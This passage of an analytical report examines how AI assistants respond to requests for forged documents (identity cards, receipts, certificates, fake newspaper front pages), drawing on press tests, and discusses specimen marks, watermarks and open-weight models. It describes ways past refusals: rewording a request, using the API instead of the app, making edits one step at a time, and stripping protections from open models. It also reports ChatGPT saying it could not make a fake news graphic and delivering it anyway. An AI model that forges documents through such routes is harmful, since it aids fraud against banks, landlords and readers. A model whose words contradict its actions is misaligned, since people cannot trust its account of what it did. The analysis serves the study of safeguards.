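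It is also nearly useless for judging partial compliance, because none of the three grades is specific to it. A passport with SAMPLE across it would presumably have counted as low-fidelity, as would one in the wrong font. The documents that reached the top grade can't have had a SAMPLE mark, though, because the mark is a noticeable defect.

The company benefits if the problem looks serious and its own product looks like the solution. AI or Not reports that its detector caught all 69 fake documents, but a perfect score on a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. The blog post gives no false-alarm rate, which a bank would need to know before using the detector on its customers. The audit didn't test the documents against barcode checks, chip readings or issuers' records.

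The apps for ChatGPT and one other product declined to make identity documents showing children, but the same models made these documents when requests came through the developer interface (API), which other software uses to reach a model. AI or Not concludes that the companies had put the safeguard in the app and not in the model. But the difference may have come partly from the outside platform that the testers used to reach the APIs, because such a platform can have its own settings.

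If a developer's app adds the SAMPLE mark, perhaps through standing instructions to the model, someone who reaches the same model another way may get a page without the mark.

### Receipts, certificates and front pages

OpenAI has publicly defended one kind of document, fake receipts. After it gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025, users began posting realistic restaurant receipts, some with stains and creases. Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) reports that the news site's own tests also produced plausible employment offers.

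According to Neowin's *OpenAI defends usage of improved image generator to create fake receipts*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to "give users as much creative freedom as possible", that fake receipts could help teach people financial literacy, and that every image carried metadata showing ChatGPT had made it. TechRadar objected in *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* that anyone can export an image without its metadata in one click.

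The teaching argument is sound, but it doesn't justify everything users were getting. Students learning to read a receipt need to see the items, the tax and the total, but they don't need creases, stains or the name of a real restaurant.

By August 2026 ChatGPT had become more cautious about receipts, judging by one journalist's test. In TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence*, she asked for a €508 receipt from a café she had made up. ChatGPT refused, then produced the receipt, dated 2025, when she added a few words to make the request sound harmless. It refused to change the date when she said she wanted to claim the meal on expenses, and refused again when she said the receipt was a film prop.

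She ended up with a finished receipt that had one unsuitable date. This was in effect a partial answer, although nothing suggests that anyone designed it to be one. A forger could correct the date about as quickly as a dummy number.

The same journalist got a certificate for winning a poetry competition, but not one for a doctorate in philosophy. ChatGPT seemed to spend several minutes on the doctorate before showing a message that the image might violate its rules on fraud. It refused a driving licence at once. These responses roughly match how much harm each document could do. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have offered a compromise for the doctorate, such as a certificate with visibly empty spaces for the university's name and crest.

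In China, Jiemian News and ThePaper ran hands-on tests in April 2026. Their reporters tried generating fake notices and chat screenshots, as well as the edits to identity documents mentioned earlier. Wu and colleagues, who summarise the results, caution that such tests can't show how reliably a model forges different classes of document, or how often people do it. They don't mention refusals or added marks, but their summary is too short to show that there weren't any.

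More tests have used news brands, and they are relevant to letterheads because readers also recognise and trust the design of a newspaper's front page. Schäfer reports in *Fake News* that the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for news items in the style of real outlets, using eight false claims, including one that the German chancellor had resigned. ChatGPT readily made most of the fakes, and its fakes were the most convincing. It imitated the German outlets *Tagesschau* and *Bild* but not the *New York Times* or the BBC, and OpenAI gave no specific reason for the difference.

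This supports the suspicion that the Dismislab results left open. All these outlets are well known, so fame alone can't easily explain why ChatGPT protected the American and British ones better. However, CORRECTIV only spot-checked the outlets other than *Tagesschau*, and Gemini readily imitated the *New York Times* and the BBC. *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* (Sommerhalder, 2026) reports a similar test with Swiss media, in which ChatGPT again had the most conspicuous gaps.

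In the newest result, from December 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ChatGPT's latest image generator on newspaper front pages. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reports that the generator readily imitated real papers, and Tremolada (2026), in *ChatGPT ha creato 33 false prime pagine su 36 richieste*, reports that it did so for 33 of 36 requests. One page imitated the Italian newspaper *la Repubblica* and reported an announcement that the prime minister had never made, under the names of two of the paper's journalists. ChatGPT did not replace the newspaper's design with a generic one, and the journalists' names were the equivalent of genuine signatures.

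### Has any system added SAMPLE without being asked?

There is very little evidence of how current AI systems handle such requests. The clearest dates from April 2025, when people were posting passports and identity cards made with ChatGPT. Biometric Update noted that recent documents had "sample", "not for official use" or "demo" written over them, and suggested that OpenAI "may have" introduced the labels.

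That is a cautious remark about pictures on social media. The marks may also have appeared because some users asked for a sample and the model put that word on the image. If OpenAI introduced the marks deliberately, it doesn't seem to have applied them consistently since. Abrar describes no such mark on ChatGPT's Bangladeshi card, and ChatGPT was among the models that received AI or Not's top grade.

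Other marks have appeared unasked, but they serve a different purpose:

| Mark | Where it appeared | Does it show that the document isn't valid? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sample", "demo" or "not for official use" | Some ChatGPT documents in April 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini's visible branding | Gemini's cards in the Dismislab test | Only by implication |
| A small "AI-Generated" label | Microsoft Copilot's imitations of *Tagesschau* | No |
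| Invisible watermark and signed metadata | Images from OpenAI and Google | No, and a reader needs software to find them |

Gemini's branding probably makes an AI-generated identity card easier to recognize than an AI-generated letter, because no government puts an AI company's emblem on its cards. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that only Copilot, of the four chatbots, added a visible label. That label, like the one on the Chongqing video, is not a substitute for the word SAMPLE.

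The developers' published information about their latest image models also focuses on origin. OpenAI says on a help page that its images carry signed metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. xAI, which makes Grok, has added an identifier to requests from developers so that it can trace abuse. Wu and colleagues' list of safeguards for hosted image services includes request filters, refusals, account restrictions, logging and records of origin, but not specimen marks, altered logos or neutral layouts.

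Recipients can check for the watermark more easily than they could in 2025. At that time, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had an internal tool for recognising its own images, and it wasn't clear who used it. Google opened a public checking website in October 2026. According to Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, it recognises images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A landlord who uploads a bank letter and gets no match learns only that the site found no watermark from those four companies.

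Almost all of this evidence concerns images. In one text case, from TechRadar's test, ChatGPT refused to write a sales listing for a pair of sunglasses that didn't exist. It suggested alternatives, including a listing with the word "demonstration" after it, but refused when the journalist asked for exactly that. No published test appears to have examined whether assistants mark editable files or replace real logos in them with placeholders.

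Assistants may do these things despite the lack of evidence. Reporters who test safeguards look for failures, so they are unlikely to write about an assistant that gives a café owner a plain receipt with an empty logo box. Neutral layouts may well be common in ordinary use, because a model that hasn't been told which business the receipt is for has no particular design to copy.

### Why a refusal may not last for the whole conversation

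An identity card has perhaps half a dozen details that tie it to one person. Changing any one of them can be innocent, as when a designer corrects a name on a mock-up, but changing all of them produces a card for somebody else. If a user makes these changes one at a time, a safeguard that compares each picture with the previous one finds only a small edit each time. To detect the full change, it has to compare the latest picture with the one the user uploaded.

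The conversation history is another weak point. An assistant normally keeps earlier messages available, including requests it has refused, and may use details from them when it draws a new version of the picture. That would explain how refused names ended up on ChatGPT's Bangladeshi card, though Abrar doesn't establish the cause. A developer could address this by checking each new picture against everything the assistant had refused so far.

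An assistant may also have several parts whose outputs conflict. One model writes the replies, another may draw the picture, and a separate filter may check the result. In one of CORRECTIV's runs, ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't make a graphic that presented an unsupported claim as a real outlet's news, but delivered it anyway. With the doctorate, the opposite seems to have happened. ChatGPT started on the picture, but something stopped it before the journalist could see it.

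Inconsistent refusals have a cost that is easy to calculate. If an assistant refuses a certain request 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

after *n* attempts. It is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests will fail every time and an account that keeps trying may attract attention. But a refusal rate measured on single requests can still make a safeguard look much stronger than it is against somebody who persists. A specimen mark that appears on four pages out of five has the same weakness, as a forger needs only the fifth.

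Wu and colleagues recommend that security tests follow a whole sequence of edits instead of single prompts. Dismislab did this, which is why its results are informative despite the small number of cards.

A check on the finished page is probably more promising, because it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request or how many steps it took. But if the check can only release or block the page, it will also block pages for people who would have been content with a neutral version.

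### What openly downloadable models change

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which lets people run it outside the developer's moderation. Wu and colleagues note that the user then pays for hardware, electricity and maintenance, and that licences and the law still govern what people may do with the model, but neither licences nor the law can stop the model from drawing a page.

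Protections inside the model may not last either. Abrar cites an investigation by the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice, which found that people could remove the protections of some open models within minutes. The modified models answered requests about malware and biological weapons. As Abrar describes it, the investigation didn't cover document templates, but there is no obvious reason why training a model to write SAMPLE would be harder to undo than training it to refuse.

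An open model limits what any safeguard on a hosted assistant can achieve, because the forger can switch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forger wants letters from several different banks, so that cleaning one template doesn't help with the next. Undoing the hosted assistant's measures takes 30 minutes per letter. Setting up an open model takes 180 minutes once, and each letter then takes 1 minute more than it would on the hosted assistant without any measures. For *n* letters, the added work is

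the smaller of 30*n* and 180 + *n* minutes.

A forger who needs six letters or fewer does better to stay with the hosted assistant. From the seventh letter, switching to an open model is quicker, and the safeguard's effect hardly grows after that. If the safeguard took only 2 minutes to undo, as a SAMPLE mark on a plain letter might, switching would save time only after 180 letters. Open models therefore mainly reduce the value of strong safeguards against people who forge regularly. They make little difference to weak safeguards, which cause little delay anyway.

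All this assumes that the open model's pages are as good as a hosted model's, which they apparently weren't in June 2026, at least for identity documents. Of the 16 models AI or Not tested, the ones with open weights were all among the eleven whose documents had visible flaws. A refusal from one of the better hosted models therefore still denied a better document to a forger who couldn't get another of them to cooperate.

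That advantage may already have shrunk. Wu and colleagues list several open releases available by October 2026, and at least one can edit a selected part of a picture and work from up to ten reference images. Independent tests are still needed to show how well it handles documents.

Image quality matters less for a bank letter or a receipt, because an open language model can write the text and the forger can lay it out in a word processor. A hosted assistant that marks such a page as a sample or makes it generic mostly affects people, honest or not, who would rather not go to that trouble.
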